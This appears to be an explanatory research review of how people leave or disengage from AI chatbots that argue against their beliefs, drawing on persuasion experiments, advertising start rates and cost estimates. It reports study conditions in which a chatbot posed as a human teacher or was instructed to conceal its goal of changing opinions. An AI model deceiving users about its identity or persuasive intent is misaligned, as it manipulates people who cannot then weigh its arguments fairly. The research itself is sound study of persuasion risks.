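# User exit and disengagement when an AI system challenges a person's beliefs

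## What leaving means when an AI disagrees with someone

Most of what researchers know about AI's power to change minds comes from experiments with paid participants. A participant in such an experiment opens an online survey, rates a policy, and then has to exchange at least two messages with a chatbot that argues for one side, often the one the participant opposes, before moving on and collecting the fee. Someone who gets the same argument from the same chatbot outside an experiment can close the window at any point without losing a fee.

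Closing the window is the plainest case of exit, which means ending a conversation with an AI by one's own choice before it has run its course. Exit belongs to a wider class of reactions, disengagement, along with changing the subject, asking for a different answer, typing "ok" until the argument peters out, and not coming back. Each of these cuts down how much of a belief challenge gets through. (A belief challenge is any reply or conversation in which an AI argues against something the person believes or has just said.)

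User exit reduces both welcome and unwelcome persuasion. A chatbot that could talk people out of a conspiracy theory has no effect on those who leave before it presents the evidence, and a chatbot that spreads a conspiracy theory is limited in the same way. Estimating how far AI could shift opinion across a population therefore requires knowing both how much a conversation changes the views of people who stay and how many people stay when they aren't being paid.

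### How the standard experiment runs

The procedure varies little from one research group to the next. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, describe a recent version in useful detail. They wanted to know whether a chatbot persuades less when people learn that it is an AI, or that someone has instructed it to persuade them. Their participants went through these steps:

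1. They signed up through Prolific, an online marketplace where people take part in studies for money. The researchers set quotas for sex, age and party so that the sample would resemble the British public.
2. They wrote a few sentences about what they would change in the world. A language model judged whether the answer was coherent, and anyone who failed went back to Prolific, as did people who failed both of two attention checks.
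3. They rated their support for one policy, drawn at random from a pool, on sliders running from 0 to 100.
4. The survey software assigned them at random to one version of the study. Here the versions differed only in what people learned about the chatbot before and during the chat.
5. They talked with the chatbot, which had instructions to say hello and then start persuading. A "continue" button appeared after the second exchange. They could press it or carry on for a few more.
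6. They rated the same policy on the same sliders, answered questions about the conversation, and read a debriefing that revealed the chatbot's instructions.

A turn is one message from the person together with the AI's reply. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) count turns the same way in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, but usage varies. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr call a turn a "round", while in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) participants earn a fee per "round", which evidently means a whole dialogue of several turns. When the chatbot speaks first, someone who reads its opening argument and writes nothing has completed no turns but has already seen some of the persuasion.

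People may move a slider a little between the two ratings for reasons other than the conversation, so researchers compare them with a control group, who answer the same questions without having the persuasive conversation. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), the control group watched an unrelated video. The per-conversation effect is the average difference between the two groups.

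Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's control group also talked to the persuasive chatbot, but without any disclosure, because they were testing the effect of disclosure. The shift of nearly thirteen points they report for that group is a change from before the conversation to after it, not a difference between people who had the conversation and people who didn't.

A per-conversation effect also averages over conversations that challenge a belief and conversations that don't. The chatbot in this design argues for an assigned policy whether or not the participant already likes it, and if they do, it is instructed to make them like it more. The people who would most want to leave a challenge are therefore counted together with people who are enjoying hearing that they were right.

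### What holds people in place

The "continue" button and the fee work together as a restraint. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr modelled their study on earlier experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which paid participants a fixed sum and required only two turns. Screening also helps by keeping out people who won't bother to write a couple of coherent sentences, who would probably have written the least to the chatbot.

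Before *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a study of the 2024 US presidential election, was published, one of its referees raised the concern that people who sign up for a task may be more open to a chatbot's arguments than voters in a real campaign. Participants agree to spend several minutes with the chatbot, on a survey platform where they expect to finish what they start, without the distraction and cynicism of a campaign.

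Designs of this type amount to forced exposure, because participants must receive the persuasive content to complete the study and be paid. The word "forced" is slightly unfair, since participants consent and can walk out, and those in the belief-tracing study were told in advance that they could stop at any time.

It is reasonable to keep participants in the conversation when testing whether an argument works on people who hear it. If everyone were free to leave, an experiment might find a small average effect without showing whether the argument was weak or too few people had heard it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that people in a real campaign could ignore the outreach or leave sooner, so their design cannot capture whether a disclosure puts people off talking to the chatbot in the first place.

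Compulsion doesn't fully explain why people stay. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants typically continued well past the two required turns, which the researchers take to mean that people found it engaging to discuss politics with an AI. That seems a fair reading, but writing a few more messages is easy for someone who has already set aside time for a paid study. The researchers also say that perhaps the most important constraint on AI persuasion in practice is how willing people are to keep up a demanding political discussion outside a survey, and that the extent of this willingness is unclear.

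### Leaving the chat and leaving the study

Reports of these experiments nearly always include a figure for attrition, the loss of participants from a study before researchers record their final attitude. Readers can easily mistake this figure for a measure of exit, but attrition and exit can each occur without the other.

Leaving the conversation is different from leaving the study, and the attrition figure counts only people who leave the study. A participant who finds the chatbot tiresome might press "continue" at the first opportunity and then fill in the second set of sliders. The attrition figure does not include them, although they left the conversation about as early as the rules allow. Another participant might talk to the chatbot until the turns run out, then abandon the questionnaire because the doorbell rings. That person counts as attrition despite sitting through the whole challenge.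 Only someone who closes the browser in the middle of the chat leaves the conversation and the study at the same time.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, lost participants in several ways. Some people accepted the study and never opened the survey. Others began it and quit before giving a final opinion. A few reached the end of the survey but were excluded from the analysis because the AI had received no response from them during the chat. These all count as lost cases, but most of them aren't evidence of how people react to being contradicted, because the person left before the AI spoke or had a microphone that didn't work. The paper attributes most of the losses to technical problems.

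Dropout records can also leave it unclear when a person quit. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr classify each dropout by the last survey page the person submitted, so someone who quits before submitting a page is recorded under the previous one. This is a sensible way to check whether one version of the study drove away more people than another, which was their purpose, but it doesn't identify the turn in the conversation at which someone quit. Another referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* asked for the point in the conversation at which people dropped off, out of concern that those willing to continue might also be more amenable to the AI.

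Low attrition is a good sign that the comparison between groups is sound, but it provides very little evidence that people tolerate belief challenges when they have a choice.

### Where a person can drop away

Outside the laboratory, people start dropping out before the conversation begins. Most invitations to talk with a person or a machine go unanswered, so anyone deploying a persuasive chatbot has to consider its start rate, the share of people offered a conversation who send at least one message.

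Some people who start a conversation leave partway through. A useful measure of this is the exit hazard, the probability that someone still in the conversation leaves at a given turn. Average conversation length doesn't show whether people leave at a steady rate or at the first sign of disagreement. If they leave at the first sign of disagreement, they won't see even a very strong argument that comes in a later reply.

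A person can also stay in the conversation but disengage from the subject. They may ask about something else, give one-word answers, or have the AI answer the same message again (regeneration), perhaps hoping for a more agreeable answer. A log that counts only turns would record all of this as continued engagement.

A person may also leave by not returning for another conversation. A single conversation seldom settles an opinion permanently. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their 2026 attitude experiments again some months later and found that most of the AI's effect had faded. They concluded that its consequences in the world may depend on how often people talk with AI. If so, someone who disliked the first conversation and never started another has escaped most of the influence, even if they finished the first one.

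An exit alone doesn't show what the person thought of the AI's argument. People leave because they are annoyed, because their bus has come, because they have lost interest in the topic, or because the AI convinced them and there was nothing more to discuss. Counting exits therefore measures how many people stopped engaging with the argument, not how many rejected it.

### A campaign's chatbot and an everyday assistant

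How much each of these losses matters depends on who began the conversation. A political campaign, charity or health agency that builds a persuasive chatbot has to find people to talk to it. Chen and colleagues call this requirement for voluntary opt-in a fundamental difficulty of AI persuasion, and they tested it by buying social media advertisements that invited people to chat. For this kind of chatbot, the start rate matters most. The exit hazard is second, and it may well be high because a stranger's chatbot offers nothing except the argument.

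Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT every week, including about politics. Nobody has to recruit these people. For example, a person asks for help with a speech and mentions in passing that a certain vaccine causes a certain disease, and the assistant replies that it does not. A start rate would be meaningless in this setting because the person is already using the assistant when the disagreement arises. The relevant measures are how often the assistant disagrees with people at all and what they do in the next message.

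People often end conversations with an assistant because they have got what they came for, so a count of departures after a disagreement is informative only when compared with departures after similar replies without disagreement. Leaving an assistant also means losing its help with a task, such as writing a speech, whereas users of a campaign's chatbot lose nothing by leaving. The assistant's users therefore have a reason to accept the correction, or to work around it and carry on.

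Paid experiments don't closely resemble either situation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented their chatbot as outreach from a campaign, which is closer to the situation where people are recruited, but their participants took part for a fee.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller built his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* around the distinction underlying this discussion. He argued that a person must receive a message and then accept it before it can change their opinion. By receiving a message, he meant both being exposed to it and comprehending it. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, attributes this two-step account to past research.

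He gave each step a rule, and Magazinnik reproduces both in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a set of MIT lecture slides. The more mentally engaged people are with an issue, the more likely they are to receive messages about it. People also tend to resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only to the extent that they know enough to notice the clash. A test of the theory can therefore take the steps in order. *The RAS Model*, a study of the 1988 Canadian election, proposes to examine first who received the parties' messages and then who accepted them.

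Chen and colleagues applied the scheme to AI. They object that nearly all earlier research starts at the second stage, acceptance. Those studies use forced exposure, which secures the first stage, reception, so the per-conversation effect describes acceptance among people who were paid, if not required, to listen. Estimating the effect on everyone who was offered the conversation, whether or not they took part (an intention-to-treat effect), also requires accounting for reception.

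Multiplying the two may give the wrong answer, though, because the same traits can affect both. Under Zaller's rules, politically engaged people are the most likely to take up a political conversation and the best equipped to resist an argument from the other side. The referee who worried about volunteers expected the opposite, that people who choose to talk to a chatbot are more persuadable. Both are plausible, and they would require corrections in different directions.

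In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still judged the core of his model sound after twenty years, but conceded that his book had overstated the importance of the opinions it explains, which are the positions people state in surveys. A slider rating given a minute after a chat is an opinion of that kind, so even a message that a person receives and accepts may affect their vote less than the rating suggests.

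Conversation also fits the scheme less well than a news broadcast does, because the person decides after each reply whether to continue. Someone who finds the first reply unconvincing can leave and never receive a later one that might have persuaded them.

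## How many people start a conversation with a persuasive chatbot

In their 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues measured how much a chatbot persuaded people who were paid to talk to it. They then bought advertisements to find out how much it costs to get people to start a conversation with it.

### What the chatbot did to paid participants

In their first experiment, in December 2024, the researchers asked 5,150 people on Prolific whether immigrants living in the United States illegally should be eligible for the reduced tuition that state colleges offer residents. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group watched a video on an unrelated topic, and another watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the policy. The other two chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which introduced itself as an AI to one group and posed as a teacher called Nicole from El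 Paso to the other. The typical participant in a chat wrote four or five messages, totaling about a hundred words.

The video and the chatbot each raised support for the policy by roughly 13 percentage points immediately and roughly 5 points a month later, compared with the unrelated video.

A second experiment in March 2025, with 5,267 people, added two issues and used shorter videos of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot moved opinion by 20 points on tuition, 12.5 points against a $15 federal minimum wage, and 6 points in favour of letting transgender people use the restroom that matches the gender they live as. The videos moved opinion on the same issues by 19, 10 and 10 points. Across the three issues, the two methods did equally well at changing whether people agreed with the policy, and the videos did slightly better on a finer five-point scale.

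Even among people who initially opposed the chatbot's position, the conversation moved opinion by 17, 10.5 and 7 points, so the chatbot can evidently persuade opponents who talk with it. But a video has a practical advantage because it plays whether or not the viewer responds, while a chatbot that receives no reply delivers only its greeting.

### Three ways of finding people to talk to

In February 2025 the researchers spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's social media platforms, inviting people to chat with an AI and offering no payment. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts. Of those, 650 clicked and 55 wrote at least one message to the chatbot, a start rate of about 0.4%, or one in 264. More than nine in ten of those who clicked left without writing a message.

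In March they tried again and offered a $1 gift card. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 248 opened the survey, 102 (about 1.2%) wrote a first message and 73 (about 0.9%) wrote a second. Of those who wrote a first message, 28% dropped out before writing a second.

The start rate was about three times as high with the dollar as without it. The dollar may not account for all of the difference, because the two campaigns ran a month apart with different advertisements and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to them. The dollar also attracted people who had no interest in the conversation. Of the 168 people who left an email address to claim the gift card, at least 66 hadn't written anything to the chatbot. In the typical conversation from this campaign, the person saw only the greeting, which asked for their opinion and contained no argument.

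These rates depend on who counts as having received an offer. Many of the 8,253 may have scrolled past without noticing the advertisement. If only the 248 who opened the survey count, the start rate rises to 41%. The lower rate, which counts all 8,253, is the useful one for a campaign because it has to pay to reach everyone.

The third method was Prolific itself, where a conversation costs about $2.39, including the participant's payment, the platform's fee and the cost of running the model. People on Prolific are looking for paid tasks, so this method doesn't show how often the general public would start a conversation.

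### From conversations to persuaded voters

Chen and colleagues used these prices to calculate the cost per persuaded voter, assuming that every conversation has the effect of about 5 points that they measured a month after the first experiment. If one conversation in twenty changes a mind, persuading a voter costs twenty times as much as a conversation.

| How people arrived | What counts as a conversation | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
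|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | One message | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 gift card | One message | $2.64 | $53 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 gift card | Two messages | $3.69 | $74 |
| Prolific | Paid participation | $2.39 | $48 |

The two-message row isn't in the paper but can be calculated from its figures. Advertisements, gift cards and computing for all 102 conversations cost about $269. Dividing that by 73 instead of 102 raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $74. If unpaid conversations dropped off at the same rate, their cost per persuaded voter would rise from $74 to about $103.

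The stricter count seems better to me as a basis for the estimate only in the sense that it is less generous.

Someone who stops after one message has read only one reply to their view, whereas participants in the experiments typically wrote four or five messages. The full 5 points is therefore probably too high an estimate of the chatbot's effect on either group from Meta.

The 5-point figure is approximate. The paper's appendix puts the effect on the tuition question a month later at 6.9 points, and 5 is closer to the average over the three related questions that participants answered. "Persuaded voter" is also a loose term, because someone who changes their answer about tuition fees may not change their vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites research in other fields where effects on attitudes did not always match effects on behaviour,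 although its own experiments found that AI conversations had sizeable effects on political actions such as signing a real petition.

The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. The published range is $48 to $75, a dollar wider than before, and the figure for traditional campaigning is still $100 (Hedrih, 2026, *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*).

### Is the chatbot really cheaper than a video?

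That $100 is the estimated cost of persuading one voter with an unskippable YouTube advertisement. It makes the chatbot appear cheaper, but it depends heavily on one assumption.

Chen and colleagues used a price of $50 per thousand video views, which political practitioners gave them. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in a real campaign, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%, and the researchers used 1%. This reduces the video's effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one person persuaded per 2,000 views, at a cost of $100. They left the chatbot's effect at its full survey value.

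With the median answer, the video's effect is 0.7 points, so about one viewer in 143 changes their mind, at a cost of about $7 per person persuaded. The chatbot costs seven to ten times as much. The video would match the cheapest chatbot estimate, the $48 from Prolific, if it kept only a little over 2% of its survey effect.

The researchers chose the low figure because field studies often find that campaign persuasion has minimal effects, and because experts tend to be overconfident about what persuades people. The choice also works against their own conclusion that chatbots do not currently pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods of mass persuasion. Using the median strengthens that conclusion but removes the basis for the claim that chatbots may be cheaper.

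The chatbot's effect should also be cut, because when the researchers compared transcripts, they found the people from Prolific more persuadable or more willing to engage than those from Meta. But the cut should be smaller than the 86% for video, because a person typing replies is paying at least some attention, while a viewer can look away as a video plays. If the chatbot were half as effective on people recruited by advertisement, the costs of $53 and $74 would double to $106 and $148.

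The estimates of scale have a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues calculate that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, while showing the $1 offer to 130 million American adults could win 57,000. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes. Per million people who see the advertisement, the video wins 500 votes under the 1% assumption and 7,000 under the 14% assumption, while the chatbot wins about 440. The chatbot's number may also be too high, because a university ran the advertisements, and universities tend to get better response rates than other sponsors.

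Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models released in 2025 on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than campaign advertisements. On tuition, the models in the first of their two experiments moved opinion by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 points for the models and about 6 for a video, although the video figure is an adjusted estimate from the earlier study. If a lead of that size lasted for a month, the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter would fall to between $21 and $49, still at least three times the $7 for video. And a more persuasive model would still not affect people who never open the chat.

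### Offers from a website, a school and a clinic

Publicity can bring people to a chatbot without advertising. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories. When they published it, they also set up DebunkBot, a public website where anyone could have a similar conversation. Dollman (2025) reported in *Debunkbot Analysis* that more than 30,000 people visited the site in its first few months, and that the vast majority left without completing the conversation.

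Many visitors seem to have left before the AI argued with them. The site first asks visitors to describe a conspiracy theory they find credible, explain why, and rate how sure they are of it. The ten most common theories account for over 15,000 mentions, so many visitors evidently typed out a belief and then gave up. Dollman also thinks the site's invitation to "test your beliefs against an AI" sounds slightly antagonistic, which may put off some people and attract others who want an argument.

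Health chatbots have had much higher uptake. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) offered a chatbot to parents of girls at middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province in China. It answered questions about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. Of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group whom the researchers could follow up, 1,054 (81%) used it.

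That percentage leaves out some people who could have declined. The researchers assigned 1,603 parents to the chatbot, and if none of the parents they lost track of had used it, the rate would be 66%. About one in ten eligible parents also did not join the trial. Accounting for both groups, between 59% and 74% of the eligible parents approached would have used the chatbot, still around fifty times the start rate for the $1 advertisement.

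How people were offered the chatbot probably explains much of the gap. Class teachers recruited the parents, who had two weeks to try the chatbot and were deciding whether to vaccinate their own daughters. The chatbot was also not challenging most of these parents' beliefs. About 74% of the chatbot group were already willing to vaccinate, and they mostly asked about matters such as side effects and eligibility. Over the two weeks, 7.1% of that group had their daughters vaccinated or made an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents who received the usual information, but willingness to vaccinate did not differ measurably between the groups. The chatbot seems to have helped willing parents act more than it changed the minds of unwilling ones.

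The chatbot's design can matter too. *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* reports a randomised trial of two versions. In the trial, 79.7% of participants completed at least one session with a version organised around their "stage of change" (how ready they were to act), compared with 57.8% with the standard version. Everyone in the trial had already enrolled, so both figures would be lower as a share of all older adults who might have received an invitation.

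### Whether the people who decline are different

DebunkBot's visitors were very different from the people a debunking campaign would most want to reach. Among the group who finished and answered demographic questions, 68% were Democrats or leaned that way and 11.5% were Republicans. More of this group had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. A third of those who finished refused to let researchers use their data, and Dollman suspects that these more distrustful visitors are the ones most worth studying. The AI that screened the answers judged that 44% of the people who wrote something in the box for a conspiracy theory had not described one.

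In the vaccine trial, by contrast, Hou and colleagues report that users and non-users in the chatbot group were similar in most of the characteristics they recorded. This fits with how the parents came to the chatbot, since a school that offers it to a whole class will reach people who would never have searched for it. But people of similar age, income or education could still differ in how open they are to persuasion.

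A better test would ask people whether they want to talk to an AI and then assign some of them against their wishes. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) used this design for emotional support. Its final sample included 175 people who chose an AI partner and got one, and 88 who wanted a human but got an AI. The AI's advantage appeared only among people who had chosen it. Persuasion may differ, since someone who dislikes talking to an AI might still find its facts convincing, but the same design would show whether a political chatbot is less persuasive to people who would normally decline to talk to it.

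The DebunkBot researchers have suggested ways to bring the chatbot to believers. Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind* describes two: placing the chatbot in Reddit forums popular with conspiracy theorists, and buying Google advertisements that appear when people search for related terms. Either would probably reach more believers than a website that people learn about from science news, but those believers would still have to click and type, and very few people did so on Meta.

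### People who are already talking to an AI

All these start rates concern chatbots that someone has to promote. A serious objection to using them as a guide to AI's political influence is that people increasingly go to general-purpose assistants on their own. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, argue that AI's use in politics is inevitable as language models replace search engines. Chen, Kalla and Le argue that if people rely on AI systems for political information and election advice, a malicious actor who took over such a system could run a persuasion campaign without having to find an audience.

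The objection is right about recruitment costs, and the numbers could be large. Suppose that 100 million people use an assistant in a week and that one in a hundred brings up a contested political subject. That would be a million people, close to the 1.1 million two-message conversations that Chen and colleagues project from advertising to 130 million American adults. Another million conversations would follow the next week at no extra cost.

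The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, however, and the strength of the objection depends on the real figure. The weekly audience that Hackenburg and colleagues describe does not show how many people raise a contested belief. Even a reliable count of political conversations would overstate the number of belief challenges, because someone who asks when the polls close has not expressed a belief to dispute, and the assistant may agree with someone who does express one.

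## How many people leave once the conversation has begun

When Chen and colleagues offered a $1 gift card on Meta, 28% of the people who wrote a first message to the chatbot left before writing a second. In most of the paid experiments below, where participants who abandon the study give up the fee, between 3% and 8% fail to finish. Far more participants end the conversation early but answer the remaining questions, which doesn't count as attrition.

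### The largest set of paid conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments to test whether AI persuades better than skilled people do. They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals and then entered a text chat. Software immediately matched the participant with an AI that argued for the proposal, a human who argued for it, or an AI that chatted about non-political topics. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person.

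The AI was compared with human persuaders who were hard to match. Besides 132 ordinary Prolific workers, they included 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Forty-three of the debaters returned for the second experiment after about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

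Compared with the non-political chat, the AI moved opinion by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ordinary workers moved it by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9, tournament winners by 7.2, and debaters by 8.3, or 9.7 after coaching. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

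After the second turn, participants could end the chat and go straight to the final questions, which saved time without forfeiting anything. Otherwise the chat stopped after ten turns, or when either side had been silent for four minutes. The pay was about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a 14-minute chat, the median length in the first three experiments.

Between 3.5% and 5.0% of matched participants never gave a final rating or made a donation decision. In the first two experiments, this attrition was lower among people who talked with an AI than among people who talked with a human. The AI was still ahead in calculations that accounted for this difference. Attrition was also low among people who talked with an AI about nonpolitical topics, which suggests that whether the partner was an AI or a human mattered more than whether the partner was arguing. In the third and fourth experiments, attrition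 did not differ detectably between groups.

### Dropout in four projects

Three other projects help show what these percentages measure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr varied what 1,500 British participants learned about a persuasive chatbot before talking to it. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to a chatbot that either agreed or disagreed with them. For *The AI's Poker Face*, 616 people in Britain said whether they thought feminism had gone too far or not far enough, and most then discussed the question aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

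| Study | Freedom to end the conversation | Payment | Conversation length | Did not finish the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, three attitude experiments | After turn 2, limit of 10 | About £12 an hour | Median 6 turns, 14 minutes | 4.3% to 5.0% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donation experiment | After turn 2, limit of 10 | About £12 an hour | Median 5 turns, 10 minutes | 3.5% |
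| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | After turn 2, limit of 6 | Prolific fee | Average of about 3 turns | 6.3% with no disclosure, 8.2% with an AI label, 8.1% with the label and the chatbot's intent |
| Kim and colleagues | Up to 3 messages from the participant | Paid online panel | Up to 3 messages | 2 people out of about 2,050 |
| *The AI's Poker Face* | Limit of 12 minutes | Prolific fee | Average of 10.4 minutes, about 16 turns | Losses mostly technical |

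The percentages in the last column have different starting points. Hackenburg and colleagues count from the moment the software matched someone with a partner, so their figure excludes people who left earlier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr count from the page that introduces the policy, well before the chat.

This greatly affects how the study's dropout rate should be read. The study lost 122 people from that page onward. Of those, 67 left before getting past the instructions page, which told them a chat was coming, and 32 left after the chat, while answering the final questions. Of the remaining 23, 15 left at the disclosure card or just after it, before the chat began, according to the paper. The other eight were in the group that saw no card, and they left at some point between the instructions and the end of the chat.

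At most eight people out of more than 1,500 closed the survey while the chatbot was arguing with them. Some of the 67 may have been put off by the prospect of a chat, but they can't have been reacting to anything the chatbot wrote.

Most losses in *The AI's Poker Face* were technical, but the final group sizes give a rough check on whether the conversation made people leave. The three groups that talked to the AI have 452 conversations, about 151 per group. The control group, who only recorded a short statement of their views, has 164 people. If the groups started out equal in size, each conversation group lost slightly more people on average than the control group. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, but a study of this size could also fail to detect a modest effect of the conversation on dropout.

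Its conversation times are more useful. They averaged 10.4 minutes out of a possible 12, which is 1.6 minutes short. Anyone who left before the halfway point would be at least six minutes short, so no more than about 27% of those analysed can have done so. This is good evidence that paid participants will keep talking about a contested subject, but weaker evidence about what they would do unprompted, because the AI was instructed to encourage continued dialogue.

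### Leaving the chat without leaving the study

Conversation length gives a very different impression from attrition. In the attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the median conversation lasted six turns out of a possible ten, so at least half ended with four or more turns unused. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr allowed up to six turns and report an average of 3.0 for people who saw no disclosure and 3.4 for people who learned of the chatbot's intent.

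A rough exit hazard can be worked out from these averages by assuming that the same share of people leaves after every turn, starting with the second. If *s* is the share who stay each time, the average length is:

2 + *s* + *s*² + … , continuing up to *s*⁸ where the limit is ten turns and *s*⁴ where it is six.

In the second experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with the AI averaged 6.5 turns. That corresponds to about 13% of the remaining people leaving after each turn, with a third staying to the end. An average of 3.0 turns out of six corresponds to about 48% leaving after each turn, so nearly half would leave at the first opportunity.

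The real chance of leaving at each turn probably varied more than this. Some people may press "continue" as soon as it appears while others stay for the full conversation, and chats that ended because someone went silent are counted together with chats that a participant chose to end. But no plausible adjustment would make the two studies look alike. People could leave after two turns in both, and they left the disclosure study's chatbot much sooner.

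The reason is unclear. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants a count of completed rounds, which may have encouraged them to treat two rounds as the task. Nearly all of their participants also knew that they were talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues left participants to guess whether they were talking to an AI or a human, after a live matching process that sometimes paired them with a human. It is more awkward to leave a conversation with someone who might be a person. The two studies also used different models and different policies, and neither tested any of these explanations.

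### Why people stayed longer with the AI than with debaters

People stayed for an average of 4.7 turns with coached debaters, compared with 6.5 with the AI in the same experiment. If the chance of leaving was the same after every turn, about 25% of the remaining people left after each turn with the debaters, compared with 13% with the AI.

The debaters' slower replies don't seem to explain their shorter conversations. Debaters took 110 seconds on average to send a 59-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. A second AI, which had to write at human length and speed, took 92 seconds per reply, and its conversations still lasted 6.4 turns.

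The slowed AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, so persuasiveness doesn't explain the longer conversations either. Perhaps the AI never let a conversation lapse. A human persuader can lose track of the argument, run out of things to add or fall silent for four minutes, which ends the chat. We can't tell from the average number of turns which side stopped. If the AI did keep conversations going, that might also explain the lower attrition with AI partners.

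Participants stayed for almost exactly the same number of turns with the slowed AI as with the fast one, even though they spent nearly ten minutes in total waiting for the slowed AI's replies. They also rated the slowed AI's arguments and how much they learned from it about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale, and their enjoyment about 6 points lower.

If people stayed because they liked the conversation, a worse conversation should have been shorter. However, a 294-word reply takes over a minute to read, so each turn with the slowed AI may not have taken much longer. Even so, the number of turns seems a poor measure of how much people wanted to be in the conversation.

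### Learning that the chatbot is there to persuade

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested, about as directly as a paid study can, whether people leave a conversation when warned that their partner will try to change their minds. One group saw an unlabelled chat window. A second group first saw a card stating that their partner was an AI chatbot. A third saw the same card with a highlighted warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and was supposed to conceal this goal. The warning also included the position the chatbot would argue for and the text of its instructions. The card stayed on screen for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat.

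The AI label made no meaningful difference to persuasion. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. Among people who learned of the chatbot's intent, support rose by only 6.3 points.

Hardly anyone left because of the warning. Of the 1,025 people who reached either card, five quit while the card was on screen and ten quit between the card and the chat. Ten of these fifteen had seen the full warning, and five had seen only the AI label. Even if the warning caused the whole difference, about 1% of the people who read it left because of it.

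The overall dropout rates of 6.3%, 8.2% and 8.1% are also statistically indistinguishable, but the study is too small to rule out a modest effect. The true dropout rate with the full warning could be anywhere from about one percentage point lower than with no card to five points higher. The number of people who left at the card is a better measure of its effect, because over half of all dropouts left before any card appeared.

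People who had read the warning stayed in the chat slightly longer than people who hadn't. They also reported arguing against the chatbot more in their heads and rated it as more manipulative. In this study, people resisted by discounting the argument while continuing to listen. This is encouraging for anyone who wants disclosure rules to protect people, because the warning worked on those who stayed.

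This is weaker evidence about whether such a warning would make people leave in other settings. By the time participants saw the card, they had completed the screening and the first questions. If they had quit then, they would have wasted that work and lost the fee, whereas someone who sees the same card on a campaign's website has done no work and has no fee to lose.

Some participants also stayed without fully taking part. The researchers ran the chat messages through a detector of AI-written text, which flagged 79 of the 1,500 participants. If the detector is right, about one participant in twenty had another AI write at least some of their messages. These participants all count as having finished the study, and there were several times as many of them as there were people who abandoned it during the chat.

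### When the AI disagrees instead of agreeing

None of this separates the effect of disagreement from the effect of talking to a chatbot, because many participants already agreed with the chatbot. To learn whether disagreement makes people leave, researchers have to assign some people to a chatbot that disagrees with them and others to one that agrees, then compare how many leave.

Kim and colleagues used the first half of that design. In September 2025, their participants chose a political issue that mattered to them from a list and wrote at least 100 characters about their position. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then replied as a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers randomized both the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant, so some participants talked to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them, and others to one from the opposing party that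 agreed.

The researchers were mainly interested in hostility between the parties. Compared with meeting a member of one's own party who agreed, meeting one who disagreed narrowed the gap in warmth toward the two parties by 3.1 points out of 100, and meeting a member of the other party who agreed narrowed it by 5.3. Participants' own positions on the issue didn't change, and most of the effects had disappeared when the researchers contacted them again at least a month later.

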